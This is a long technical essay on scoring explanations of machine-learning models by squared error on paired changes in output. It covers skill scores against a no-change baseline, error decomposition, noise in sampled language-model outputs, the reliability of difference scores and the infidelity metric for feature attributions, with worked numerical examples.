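Engineers have the same problem with sensors that can measure their positions relative to nearby sensors but not their positions on a map. *Error Scaling Laws for Linear Optimal Estimation from Relative Measurements* (Barooah and Hespanha, 2009) removes the ambiguity by treating one sensor's position as known. Drug researchers often compute the difference in how strongly two molecules bind to a protein. *Performance and Analysis of the Alchemical Transfer Method for Binding Free Energy* (2023) recovers individual binding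 energies from a network of such differences, then sets the remaining constant so that their average matches the average of the measured energies. This adjustment cannot correct errors in the differences.

A tester can also score some outputs directly against their known values. *Optimal measurement network of pairwise differences* (Xu, 2019) treats a direct measurement of one quantity as a link to an extra point whose value is zero. When the quantities are output errors, a link from input k to this point adds (eₖ − 0)², the squared output error on that input. In the four-input example, adding such links for inputs 1 and 3 raises the sum from 0 to 200. A constant error across a group can no longer go undetected, because each group contains an input whose error must be zero for a perfect score. The single-output score is the extreme case in which every input is linked to the extra point and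 to no other input.

Xu allocates computing time among direct measurements and differences. Calculating one molecule's binding energy usually involves more random error than calculating the difference between two similar molecules, so the best plan often combines many differences with a few direct values. In simulations with 30 quantities, the plan that minimised total variance had about 40% of the variance of the best simple rule. Testing explanations is easier when the model's outputs are exact, because one query then gives a level without random error.

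### Very close pairs

For numerical inputs, pairs can be as close together as the tester likes. Let the second input be x + h, where h is a small distance. The change error is e(x + h) − e(x). Dividing it by h gives the slope of the error between the two points, which approaches e′(x), the slope at x, as h shrinks. For a smooth error, averaging the squares gives:

C/h² → mean of e′(x)²

In the limit, the change score depends only on how steeply the output error rises and falls. The size of the error drops out.

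Suppose an explanation's error is e(x) = 0.1·sin(100x), which oscillates rapidly between −0.1 and 0.1. Its mean square over a full cycle is 0.1²/2 = 0.005, so the explanation predicts outputs well. The error's slope is 10·cos(100x), with a mean square of 10²/2 = 50. If the model is f(x) = x, its slope is 1 everywhere, while the explanation's slope varies between −9 and 11. From x = 0 to x = 0.01, the model's output rises by 0.01, but the explanation predicts a rise of about 0.094, more than nine times the actual rise.

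An explanation whose error is 10·sin(0.01x) predicts outputs poorly but local changes well. Over a full cycle, the mean square of the error is 50, while the mean square of its slope is 0.005.

The distance h between the inputs can therefore determine whether a model scores better than the no-change baseline. For the fast ripple, the errors at x and x + h have a correlation of cos(100h), so C = 0.01(1 − cos(100h)). With f(x) = x, the no-change baseline has a change score of h².

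| Distance h | C for the explanation | C for the no-change baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.000001 |
| 0.0314 | 0.02 | 0.00099 |
| 0.0628 | 0 | 0.0039 |
| 1 | 0.0014 | 1 |

When the paired inputs are 0.001 apart, the explanation does fifty times worse than predicting no change. When they are about 0.0628 apart, the length of one full ripple, the errors on both inputs are equal, so they cancel and don't affect the score. When they are 1 apart, the explanation does far better than predicting no change, because the ripple is tiny compared with the actual change in output.

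With several features, close pairs show the slope of the error only in the direction of the edit. If every edit changes only an applicant's income, C gives no information about how the error varies with age. The limit also fails for models whose outputs jump, such as decision trees. Suppose the output error has one jump of size J on an interval of length 1 and is flat elsewhere. About a fraction h of the pairs straddle the jump, so C is about hJ², and C/h² grows without bound as h shrinks. Edited texts have no such limit, since a word cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount.

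Neural networks for chemistry provide measurements of both quantities. The force on an atom is the negative slope of the energy with respect to the atom's position. In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) trained networks to predict the energies of liquid water, the forces, or both. All errors below are mean absolute errors on test data, and all predicted forces are negative slopes of the network's predicted energy.

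| Training data | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| Energies | 4.7 | 1,025.6 |
| Forces | 1.26, after fitting a constant | 18.6 |
| Both | 0.55 | 19.4 |

The network trained on energies predicted them to within a few thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, but its slopes were about 55 times less accurate than those of the network trained on forces. Training on forces left the overall level of the energy undetermined, so the researchers fitted one constant to set it. With that constant, the force-trained network also predicted energies better than the energy-trained one. An older network design produced the same ordering, but its energy errors were closer together, at 2.16 with energy training and 1.89 with force training. Each arrangement of atoms has one energy but three force components for every atom, so the forces provide far more data.

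Squaring slopes also gives extra weight to fast ripples. For a ripple of fixed height, doubling the frequency doubles the slope and quadruples the squared slope. Bigi and colleagues find a related imbalance in forces. At a given temperature, fast vibrations within molecules and slow collective motions have equal average potential energies, but the mean squared force grows with the square of the frequency. Training on squared force error therefore emphasises the vibrations, although the slow motions often matter more for applications. Scoring only very close pairs risks the same imbalance.

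### Changes that do not fit together

So far, one predictor g has supplied both outputs in every pair. An explanation can instead predict each change separately, for example when a reader considers one edit at a time. There may then be no single set of outputs that produces all the predicted changes.

Suppose a reader predicts that deleting a phrase of praise will lower a review's rating by 7 points, and that adding a complaint to the shortened review will lower it by another 5. Asked about both edits together, the reader predicts a fall of 20. Going from the original to the shortened review, then to the review with the complaint, and back to the original gives −7 − 5 + 20 = 8. If the predictions came from a single g, the total would have to be zero, because each review's predicted output would appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

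[g(x₂) − g(x₁)] + [g(x₃) − g(x₂)] + [g(x₁) − g(x₃)] = 0

The triangle check can reveal errors before anyone runs the model. The model's actual changes add up to zero around the triangle, so the three change errors must add up to the predicted total of 8. Their average is 8/3, and the mean of their squares is at least (8/3)², so C over these three pairs is at least 7.1. A predicted total of zero doesn't show that the predictions are accurate, because an explanation that always predicts no change passes every triangle check.

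Predicted changes can be written as differences g(x₂) − g(x₁) if the predictor gives a change for every pair, reversing a pair always reverses the sign, and the changes around every triangle total zero. For any fixed reference input r, g(x) can be the predicted change from r to x. The changes around the triangle r, x₁, x₂ total zero, so the predicted change from x₁ to x₂ equals g(x₂) − g(x₁). When only some pairs have predictions, checking triangles is not enough. For example, four inputs linked in a ring contain no triangles, but the changes around the ring can still fail to total zero.

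*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) separates predictions of this kind into three parts: one that comes from a single set of scores, one that circulates around triangles, and one that circulates only around longer loops. It finds the scores by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared discrepancies. In the review example, this subtracts 8/3 from each of the three predicted changes. The two edits then lower the rating by about 9.7 and 7.7 points, which add up to the predicted joint effect of 17.3 before rounding.

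Twin neural network regression needs these checks too. According to *Inverting Non-Injective Functions with Twin Neural Network Regression*, researchers use the size of the violations to estimate a prediction's uncertainty. *Twin Neural Network Improved k-Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2023) notes that enforcing consistency during training lets the network learn from inputs whose true outputs are unknown, because the predicted differences around a triangle should sum to zero whatever those outputs are.

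Language models produce loops even when they predict only a direction. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three language models choose which of two households should get housing support, or which of two emergency patients should be seen first. They counted circular triples, in which a model puts A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. If the choices were random, a quarter of all triples would be circular.

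Llama had the fewest loops, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. Pokharel and colleagues explain how choices can be free of loops but change between runs, using the example of a method that picks a new random ranking each time. Its choices never form a loop within a run, but the rankings have nothing to do with the cases. Passing the triangle check therefore doesn't replace comparing predictions with the model's outputs.

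### How errors build up along a chain

Testers sometimes need to predict the effect of many successive edits. They can start from a known output and add the predicted change for each edit. The error in the final prediction is then the sum of the errors in those predicted changes.

If every predicted change in a chain is a difference between outputs of the same g, the output errors at the intermediate steps cancel when the changes are added. After k steps, the total error is e(xₖ) − e(x₀), where e(x) is the error in g's output at x. If no output error exceeds 5 points in either direction, the total cannot exceed 10 points, however long the chain is.

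The error from adding up separately predicted changes has no such limit. If the errors in the individual changes average zero, are uncorrelated and each have variance v, the total error after k steps has variance kv. With v = 1, the typical error is about 1 point after one step and 10 points after a hundred. A consistent bias builds up faster. Overstating every change by 1 point gives an error of 100 points after a hundred steps.

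Simulations of moving atoms are chains of this kind, with many tiny steps. To save time, some networks predict forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy. Bigi and colleagues tested four such networks by rotating and deforming one water molecule and returning it to its starting position. The total work done by the forces should have been zero, but it ranged from −410 to 132 meV. For networks that derive forces from an energy, the total was zero to within numerical precision.

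The most accurate direct network they trained had a force error only about 30% higher than its energy-based counterpart's. But in a simulation that should have kept the total energy constant, it heated the water by about seven degrees every trillionth of a second. A general-purpose network called ORB heated it about ten times faster, though its 15 meV total around the test loop was the smallest of the four. One loop can reveal an inconsistency, but it doesn't show how errors will build up on other routes.

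Even when the steps are derived from one function, they add up to its total change only if they include all of its changes. *Orb-v3* (2025) describes a network that computes forces as slopes of an energy but considers only a limited number of neighbours around each atom. When the set of neighbours changes, the energy can jump slightly. The slopes omit this jump, so adding them up no longer gives the exact difference in energy.

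Extra links can reduce the build-up of random errors because they provide several routes to the same input. Barooah and Hespanha show that the error variance of the best estimate from all the measurements grows in proportion to distance from the known value if there is only one route. The variance grows with the logarithm of distance in networks that resemble a two-dimensional grid, and stays below a fixed limit in those that resemble a three-dimensional grid. Xu recommends at least two routes between any two quantities so that researchers can also compare the results to find faulty measurements.

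These gains depend on errors on different links being uncorrelated. If a reader overstates the effect of every phrase of praise by 2 points, every route that adds five phrases has an error of 10. The routes agree, so comparing them does not reveal the error, and averaging them leaves it at 10.

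## When a small squared error is a good score

Subtracting one output from another removes what they have in common, just as it removes shared error. A review and its edited version usually get similar ratings, so the actual change is small, and an explanation can get a low change score without predicting anything about the edit.

Suppose the outputs on the first and second inputs each have variance σ_f² across pairs, and their correlation is r. The same algebra that gave C = 2σ²(1 − ρ) for errors gives, for outputs:

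Var(Δf) = 2σ_f²(1 − r)

If the ratings have a variance of 100 and r = 0.98, the changes have a variance of only 4. When the mean outputs before and after the edit are equal, the mean of (Δf)² is also 4. Predicting that every edit does nothing therefore gets a mean squared error of 4 on the changes, which looks excellent next to the ratings' variance of 100.

### The no-change baseline

Weather forecasters call this kind of prediction persistence: tomorrow will be like today. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast such as persistence. Its general formula subtracts the reference's score from the forecast's score, then divides by the perfect score minus the reference's score. For the change score, perfection is 0 and the no-change baseline scores B, the mean of (Δf)². Therefore:

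change skill = (C − B)/(0 − B) = 1 − C/B

A change skill of 1 means the prediction was perfect, 0 means it was no better than predicting no change, and a negative value means it was worse. In the review example, the explanation that predicted a fall of 7 where the model's output fell by 8 has a change skill of 1 − 1/64, or about 0.98.

The usual counterpart for single outputs is R², which is 1 minus the single-output score divided by σ_f². Its reference is predicting the mean output for every input. Hydrologists use the same formula to test predictions of river flow and call it the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, warn that it can overstate skill where snowmelt makes flows strongly seasonal, because the yearly mean is then easy to beat. R² on reviews has a similar weakness, because reviews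 differ so much that an explanation can get a high R² by separating enthusiastic ones from hostile ones.

### Two reversals

This example compares two explanations of the rating model, A and B, with σ_f² = 100 and r = 0.98 as before. A's output errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 3. B has a large shared error, with variance 143, and private errors with variance 0.5. All errors average zero.

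| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-output score | 9 | 143.5 |
| R² on outputs | 0.91 | −0.435 |
| Change score C | 18 | 1 |
| Change skill | −3.5 | 0.75 |

Explanation A predicts outputs well, but none of its error cancels between paired inputs, so its squared error on changes is four and a half times that of the no-change baseline. Explanation B's squared error on changes is only a quarter of the baseline's, even though it predicts outputs worse than a constant would.

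When the errors have equal variances and no mean error, one formula covers both cases:

change skill = 1 − (1 − R²)(1 − ρ)/(1 − r)

Change skill is higher than R² when the errors are more strongly correlated within pairs than the outputs are (ρ > r). ρ is 0 for explanation A and about 0.997 for explanation B. The no-change baseline is hard to beat when pairs are closely matched. With independent errors and r = 0.98, an explanation needs an R² above 0.98 to beat it.

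The adsorption energies discussed earlier show the same problem in real data. For nearly identical arrangements, the network's error was twice the average actual difference of 0.14 eV. None of those differences could exceed 0.5 eV, so their mean square was at most 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07. The network's squared error was about 0.28² = 0.078, so its change skill was negative. Models also fail to beat simple baselines in some experiments on edited texts and some predictions of gene expression.

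### Stronger baselines

Another simple guess is sometimes more accurate than predicting no change. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (Murphy, 1992) recommends using the most accurate naive method as the reference. In weather forecasting, a weighted combination of persistence (predicting no change) and the long-term average is more accurate than either alone, so using it as the reference gives lower skill scores.

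A tester who knows the output on the first input can use the same combination, predicting that the second output will be r times as far from the overall mean as the first, on the same side. The mean squared error of this prediction is σ_f²(1 − r²). At r = 0.98 this is 3.96, hardly better than the 4 from predicting no change. At r = 0.5 it is 75, compared with 100 for no change, so loosely related pairs need the stronger baseline.

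When edits mostly push the output in one direction, a predictor can score well without distinguishing between them. Suppose that deleting a phrase of praise lowers the rating by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The mean of (Δf)² is 25 + 4 = 29. Someone who predicts a fall of 5 every time gets a change score of 4 and a change skill of 1 − 4/29 ≈ 0.86. A tester can detect this by also comparing the explanation's predictions with the average change, measured on a separate set of pairs.

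Combining large and small edits can also hide a failure on the small ones. Suppose half the edits move the output by 20 points and half by 1 point, and the explanation's change error is always 3 points, too high or too low. The overall change skill is 1 − 9/200.5, or 0.96. On the small edits alone, it is 1 − 9/1, or −8. *Forecast verification* recommends splitting varied samples into more uniform groups, if each group is large enough to give a stable score.

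### Three ways to get a change wrong

Change skill shows whether an explanation beats the baseline but not what kind of error it makes. Let s_g and s_f be the standard deviations of the predicted and actual changes, and let r_Δ be the correlation between them. Then:

C = (mean Δg − mean Δf)² + (s_g − s_f)² + 2s_g·s_f(1 − r_Δ)

The first part measures error in the average change. The second, the amplitude part, is zero when the predicted changes vary as much as the actual ones. The third is zero when the predicted and actual changes are perfectly correlated. The formula comes from writing C as the squared mean of the change error plus the error's variance, which is s_g² + s_f² − 2r_Δ·s_g·s_f, and replacing s_g² + s_f² with (s_g − s_f)² + 2s_g·s_f. Gupta and colleagues give this split for river flows. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, prove it for predictions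 from any model.

The correlation part contains s_g as a multiplier, so an explanation can reduce it by predicting smaller changes. Suppose the actual changes average zero and have a standard deviation of 2, and r_Δ is 0.5. The explanation also gets the average right. Multiplying all its predictions by a positive constant changes s_g but leaves r_Δ at 0.5:

| s_g | Amplitude part | Correlation part | C | Change skill |
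|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 7 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0 (no change) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The explanation whose predictions vary by the right amount scores the same as the no-change baseline, even though it has some information about which edits matter. Halving its predictions improves the score without adding any information. In general, C is lowest when s_g = r_Δ·s_f. If the mean change is zero, change skill is then r_Δ².

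Meteorologists call the underlying problem the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once where it predicted the storm and once where the storm occurred. The same happens with explanations of edits. Suppose one edit lowers a rating by 8 and another has no effect, but an explanation attributes the fall to the wrong edit. Its squared errors add up to 128. Predicting no change for either edit gives 64, and predicting a fall of 4 for both gives 32.

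Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show this effect in GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts global weather. They trained a version of it on squared error and tracked its temperature predictions at a scale of about 400 km. After an initial adjustment, the ratio of predicted to actual amplitude closely followed the correlation between predicted and actual values, as the formula for the lowest C implies. Training on squared error had made the forecasts too smooth. *Varda-single-1.0* (2026) suggests that the same cause partly explains why its weather model for Switzerland tends to underpredict wind speed.

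Subich and colleagues changed the correlation part so that smaller predictions no longer reduce it. In the notation used here, they replaced the multiplier s_g·s_f with the larger of s_g² and s_f². The explanation in the table would then score 4 with s_g = 2 and 5 with s_g = 1, so making its predictions smaller would no longer improve its score. Training GraphCast further with this measure improved the finest scale it represents realistically from 1,250 km to 160 km.

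Understated predictions are not always a fault, however. Gupta and colleagues distinguish between two uses of a flow forecast. A forecaster may want the actual flow to match the prediction on average, or may want to know whether the model would predict a flood if one occurred. In the table, the explanation with s_g = 1 does well for the first use. If the relationship is linear, edits with a predicted drop of 2 points lower the output by 2 points on average. But edits that actually lower the output by 8 points have an average predicted drop of only 2. These predictions would be misleadingly small for someone looking for the edits with the largest effects.

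### Correlation and sign agreement

Testers sometimes report the correlation r_Δ, or the share of pairs where the predicted and actual changes have the same sign. Suppose four edits change the model's output by −6, −2, +2 and +6. The mean of (Δf)² is 20, and four explanations score as follows:

| Predicted changes | C | Change skill | r_Δ | Signs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, +1, +3 | 5 | 0.75 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
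| −18, −6, +6, +18 | 80 | −3 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| +4, +8, +12, +16 | 100 | −4 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| −2, −6, +6, +2 | 16 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4 of 4 |

Correlation does not measure the mean and amplitude parts. Yan and colleagues prove that multiplying all the predictions by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves it unchanged. The second explanation triples every change and the third adds 10 to every change, so both have a perfect correlation despite their large errors.

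Sign agreement cannot distinguish among the first, second and fourth explanations, even though the fourth mixes up the large and small effects. Also, if 90% of the edits lower the output, always predicting "lower" gets 90% agreement.

Squared error can fall without correlation rising. In experiments on eight standard datasets, Yan and colleagues found that correlation levelled off during training while squared error kept falling. A network can reduce its squared error by correcting the mean and spread of its predictions without getting better at ranking them. Reporting the three parts of C alongside change skill would show which kind of improvement occurred.

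### Noise in the model's outputs

So far, the tester has known the model's outputs exactly. But a language model that chooses its words at random can give different answers to the same input. If the tester wants to know the probability that the model approves a loan, they have to estimate it by running the model many times.

Suppose each measured output contains independent noise with mean zero and variance τ². The measured change contains the noise from both outputs, so if the noise is also independent of the predictions:

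expected measured C = C + 2τ²

Even a perfect explanation therefore has an expected change score of 2τ². A probability p estimated from n independent yes-or-no samples has variance p(1 − p)/n. With p near 0.5 and n = 25, this is 0.25/25 = 0.01, so the floor on C is 0.02.

This floor can be larger than the effects under study. If the edits change the true probability by 0.1, up or down, the mean of (Δf)² is 0.01. Noise raises the measured baseline to 0.03, so a perfect explanation gets a change skill of only 1 − 0.02/0.03, or 0.33. Noise also lowers sign agreement, because its standard deviation in a measured change is about 0.14 and roughly a quarter of the measured changes would have the wrong sign.

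*Forecast verification* says that meteorologists mostly ignore errors in their observations, which is reasonable when those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. That condition is harder to meet with matched pairs, because the changes are small and each one contains noise from two measurements.

#### More samples

Taking more samples of each output lowers the floor, which is 0.005 with 100 samples per input and 0.001 with 500. Adding more pairs makes the estimate of the measured C more precise but doesn't lower the floor, because the estimate still includes 2τ².

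*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* makes a related distinction between prediction noise, which comes from a model's varying answers to one question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In paired comparisons of models, prediction noise was typically larger. For two versions of one model on a set of programming tasks, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its size.

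Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, also reduces noise. But unlike averaging, it can change the average output, so the tester would be scoring the explanation against a different f.

#### Shared randomness

A tester can also use the same random numbers for both inputs. Noise that affects both outputs equally then cancels like any other shared error. *Cord* (2026) gives the exact reduction in variance for a similar case, in which different settings of a text generator share random numbers on one prompt. In that case, the variance of the difference falls by twice the variance of the part of the outcome that depends only on the random draw.

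*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) uses this method to compare two models on the same prompt. Both models ran with the same random seed, so each token (a word or part of a word) was chosen using the same random values. This leaves each model's own distribution of answers unchanged and reduces the variance of the difference in scores by twice the covariance of the scores. On three benchmarks, the method needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to a matched pair, because one model regenerates its text in an altered scenario while reusing the original random values.

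Suppose a model answers yes when a random number between 0 and 1 is below its probability of yes, and an edit to the input raises that probability from 0.45 to 0.55. If both inputs use the same random number, the two answers differ only when it falls between 0.45 and 0.55, so their difference has variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With separate numbers, the variance is 0.495. Over 25 samples, sharing the random numbers lowers the squared-error floor from about 0.02 to 0.0036.

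The saving is likely to be smaller for long answers, because once an edit has changed an early word, the same random values apply to different choices later on. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also expect the greatest benefit when the two models are similar.

#### Subtracting the floor

If noise remains, the tester can estimate it from the repeated samples. For yes-or-no samples, an unbiased estimate of τ² is p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), where p̂ is the share of yes answers. The tester adds the estimates for the two inputs in each pair, averages the sums over pairs, and subtracts this average, the noise floor, from the measured values of both C and the baseline. If C is 0.025, the baseline is 0.03 and the floor is 0.02, the corrected values are 0.005 and 0.01, and change skill rises from 0.17 to 0.5.

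Another way to correct for sampling noise is to split the samples for each input into two halves, compute the change error once from each half, and multiply the two errors instead of squaring one. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out of the product. Either correction can give a negative C by chance, and change skill becomes unstable when the corrected baseline is close to zero. Subtracting separate noise estimates for each input assumes that the noise is independent between inputs. A tester who uses the same random numbers for both inputs must therefore estimate the noise in the difference directly.

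### The reliability of difference scores

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether noise makes gain scores (also called difference scores) useless. A gain score's reliability is the variance of the true differences divided by the variance of the measured differences. When the mean change is zero, this ratio is also the highest change skill we can expect from a perfect explanation scored against independent noisy measurements.

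*Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the standard formula, which assumes equal spreads before and after and independent errors of measurement:

reliability of the difference = (ρ₁₁ + ρ₂₂ − 2ρ₁₂)/(2 − 2ρ₁₂)

Here ρ₁₁ and ρ₂₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, and ρ₁₂ is the correlation between them. In the rating model, the outputs have a variance of 100 and r = 0.98. If we add noise with variance 2 to each output, each measured output has a reliability of 100/102, or about 0.98, and the correlation between them is 98/102, or about 0.96. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.5 for the difference. Half of the variance in the measured difference is noise, although noise makes up only about 2% of the variance in each measured output.

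Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, concluded that gain scores are rarely useful. One of their objections was that a gain score depends systematically on the error in the first measurement. People who score low on the first test partly through bad luck will tend to appear to improve. A similar problem can arise in testing explanations if a tester selects reviews because their measured ratings are high. Some of those ratings will be high by chance, so even an edit with no effect will seem to lower them. The tester can avoid this by using one set of samples to select the reviews and another to measure the changes.

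Cronbach and Furby preferred regression adjustment to subtraction for most purposes. They argued that subtraction arbitrarily gives the first score a weight of exactly one, when the data might support a different weight. Analysts of clinical trials also use regression adjustment.

Critics replied that differences with low reliability can still be useful for some purposes. Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, challenged the objection as it applied to experiments that compare treatment groups. If everyone's true gain is exactly 5 points, the true gains have no variance and the measured gains have zero reliability, but an experiment can still easily detect the average gain. *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power* (1989) accepts this point but adds that the reliability of the two original measurements still affects an experiment's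 power to detect a change. *The reliability paradox* describes the converse problem in cognitive psychology. Researchers favour tasks that produce similar effects in everyone, which makes those tasks poor at distinguishing between people.

Tests of explanations can have the same problem. If every edit lowers the output by about 5 points, a tester can measure the average effect well but cannot tell whether an explanation identifies the edits with larger effects.

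Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, challenged the assumptions behind the pessimistic figures. Textbooks usually assumed that scores had the same spread before and after teaching, which makes differences look least reliable. But teaching often changes the spread, because some people learn more than others. In one of their cases, the first scores had a tenth of the spread of the second, and the difference had a reliability of 0.89. They also showed that, with a correlation of 0.2 between the true scores, raising the reliability of both tests from 0.30 to 0.75 raised the reliability of the difference from 0.25 to 0.70.

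These replies are weaker for matched pairs, because a small edit seldom changes the spread of the outputs much and the outputs within a pair are highly correlated by design. *Piecewise latent growth modeling* accepts that differences can be reliable when true changes vary enough, but it attributes their unreliability to a correlation that is high relative to the reliabilities.

However, Williams and Zimmerman found that differences are more reliable when the errors in the two measurements are positively correlated. Cronbach and Furby distinguished between independent measurements and "linked" ones, such as two scores from a single sitting, whose errors may be correlated. Using the same random numbers for both inputs can create such a link deliberately. In the rating example, a correlation of 0.75 between the noise in the two outputs would reduce the noise variance in the difference from 4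 to 1 and raise its reliability from 0.5 to 0.8.

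## Infidelity, the squared-change score for feature attributions

Feature attributions have had a squared-change score of their own since 2019, when Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced infidelity. It tests an explanation of one input, x. The explanation is a list of weights φ, one for each feature. The tester draws a random perturbation I, subtracts it from x, and runs the model on x and on x − I. Multiplying each feature's perturbation by its weight and adding the results gives the predicted change, Iᵀφ. Then:

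infidelity = mean of (Iᵀφ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Infidelity is the change score C with x − I as the first input of every pair and x as the second. Since f(x) is known, it is also the mean squared error of the anchored predictions f(x) − Iᵀφ for the perturbed inputs.

Earlier researchers set groups of features to a baseline value and measured the correlation between the summed attributions and the resulting changes in output. Yeh and colleagues allowed any distribution of perturbations and replaced correlation with squared error, which is easier to minimise. Squared error also penalises predicted changes that are all too large by the same factor, whereas correlation does not.

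### A worked example

Take f(x) = x² at x = 3, and let I be +1 or −1 with equal probability.

| I | x − I | Actual change, f(x) − f(x − I) | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 9 − 4 = 5 | φ |
| −1 | 4 | 9 − 16 = −7 | −φ |

The infidelity is ½[(φ − 5)² + (φ − 7)²], which simplifies to (φ − 6)² + 1. The best weight is 6, which is the slope of x² at 3, and its infidelity is 1. A weight of zero is equivalent to the no-change baseline and has an infidelity of 37, so the best weight has a change skill of 1 − 1/37, or about 0.97.

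No weight can remove the last 1, because the model curves and the explanation is straight. The weight fixes only the slope of a line, so it is worth comparing several lines with a slope of 6:

| Line | Error at 2 | Error at 3 | Error at 4 | Mean squared error at 2 and 4 | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6x − 8 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6x − 9 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6x + 992 | +1,000 | +1,001 | +1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

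The line 6x − 8 predicts both perturbed outputs exactly but misses f(3) by 1, and that miss accounts for all of its infidelity. Adding 1,000 to the intercept ruins every predicted output and leaves the infidelity at 1. In general, for a line with output error e:

infidelity = Var(e(x − I)) + (mean of e(x − I) − e(x))²

The first term is the variance of the errors at the perturbed inputs. The second is the squared difference between the average of those errors and the error at x.

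Yeh and colleagues contrast infidelity with Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar's 2018 metric, which requires an explanation to capture the function's values instead of the differences between them. At the two perturbed inputs, a score of that kind would be 0, 1 and 1,000,000 for the three lines.

Each explained input has its own weights, so averaging infidelity over a hundred inputs hides a hundred constants, one per input. Scoring a hundred separate matched pairs does the same.

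### The weights with the lowest infidelity

With one feature, setting the derivative of the infidelity to zero gives:

φ* = mean of I·[f(x) − f(x − I)] / mean of I²

In the example this is ½(5 + 7)/1 = 6. The formula is ordinary least squares with the line forced through the origin, because a perturbation of zero must change the output by zero. With several features, it becomes:

φ* = (mean of IIᵀ)⁻¹ · mean of I·[f(x) − f(x − I)]

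Here IIᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the perturbation of feature i times that of feature j. The best weights are unique if the average of this matrix has an inverse, which requires perturbations in enough different directions.

Yeh and colleagues write the solution in terms of integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages the model's slopes along the straight path between two inputs. Multiplying those average slopes by I gives f(x) − f(x − I), so the two forms agree. Yeh and colleagues call the solution a smoothed version of integrated gradients.

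Forcing the line through the origin can change the slope. Suppose I is +1 or −3 in the x² example, so the perturbed inputs are 2 and 6. The actual changes are 5 and −27, and the best weight is (5 + 81)/10 = 8.6, with an infidelity of 7.2. A line with a free intercept would pass through both perturbed points with a slope of 8, but it would miss f(3) by 3 and have an infidelity of 9. LIME fits an intercept, so its weights may not minimise infidelity even with the same perturbations.

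### How the perturbations determine the best explanation

Several familiar attribution methods minimise infidelity for some choice of perturbation, as Yeh and colleagues prove.

| Perturbation | What minimises infidelity |
|---|---|
| Move all features to a baseline x₀ at once | Any weights whose contributions add up to f(x) − f(x₀), a property called completeness |
| Change one feature by a tiny amount | The gradient, which lists the model's slopes at x |
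| Set one feature to zero | Occlusion: each contribution is the fall in output when that feature is removed |
| Set random groups of features to zero, with a particular weighting by group size | Shapley values, which SHAP estimates |

A contribution here is a weight multiplied by the change in that feature. The weighting in the last row is largest for very small and very large groups. It is infinite for removing every feature at once, and this infinite weight forces the contributions to add up to the total difference.

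For example, let f(a, b) = ab, with a = 3, b = 2 and a baseline of zero. The output is 6, and setting either feature or both to zero reduces it by 6. The gradient gives weights of 2 and 3. The Shapley values are both 3, which correspond to weights of 1 and 1.5.

| Weights | Infidelity, one feature set to zero | Infidelity, both set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: 2 and 3 | 0 | 36 |
| From Shapley values: 1 and 1.5 | 9 | 0 |

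Each explanation scores perfectly on one set of pairs and poorly on the other. When the only perturbation sets both features to zero, it provides one equation, which cannot determine two weights. Weights of 2 and 0, which give all the credit to a, therefore also score a perfect 0, as do weights of 0 and 3, which give all the credit to b.

Very small perturbations cause a different problem, because even poor attributions then get low scores. In the x² example with I = ±h, infidelity is h²(φ − 6)² + h⁴. At h = 0.1, the best weight scores 0.0001, but a weight of zero still scores only 0.36. The score therefore means little unless it is compared with the no-change baseline. Yeh and colleagues also prove that the infidelity of the gradient is at most half the squared maximum curvature times the mean fourth power of the perturbation's length. In this example, that bound is 2h⁴.

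The gradient can wrongly predict the effect of a large perturbation. Yeh and colleagues construct a function of two features, a and b, whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow bands. At the point (20, 11.9), the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which implies that b has no effect, but raising b to 15.9 increases the output to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very wide neighbourhood gives roughly (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the increase of 2. SmoothGrad applies the same idea by averaging the explanations for many noisy copies of an input.

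### Slopes and contributions

The infidelity formula multiplies weights by perturbations, so the weights need to act as slopes. Many methods, including SHAP, return contributions, which have already been multiplied by the feature's distance from a baseline. In the example of f = ab, the contributions are 3 and 3, so for I = (3, 2) the formula predicts a change of 3 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 15. The actual change is 6, so correct Shapley values get an infidelity of (15 − 6)² = 81.

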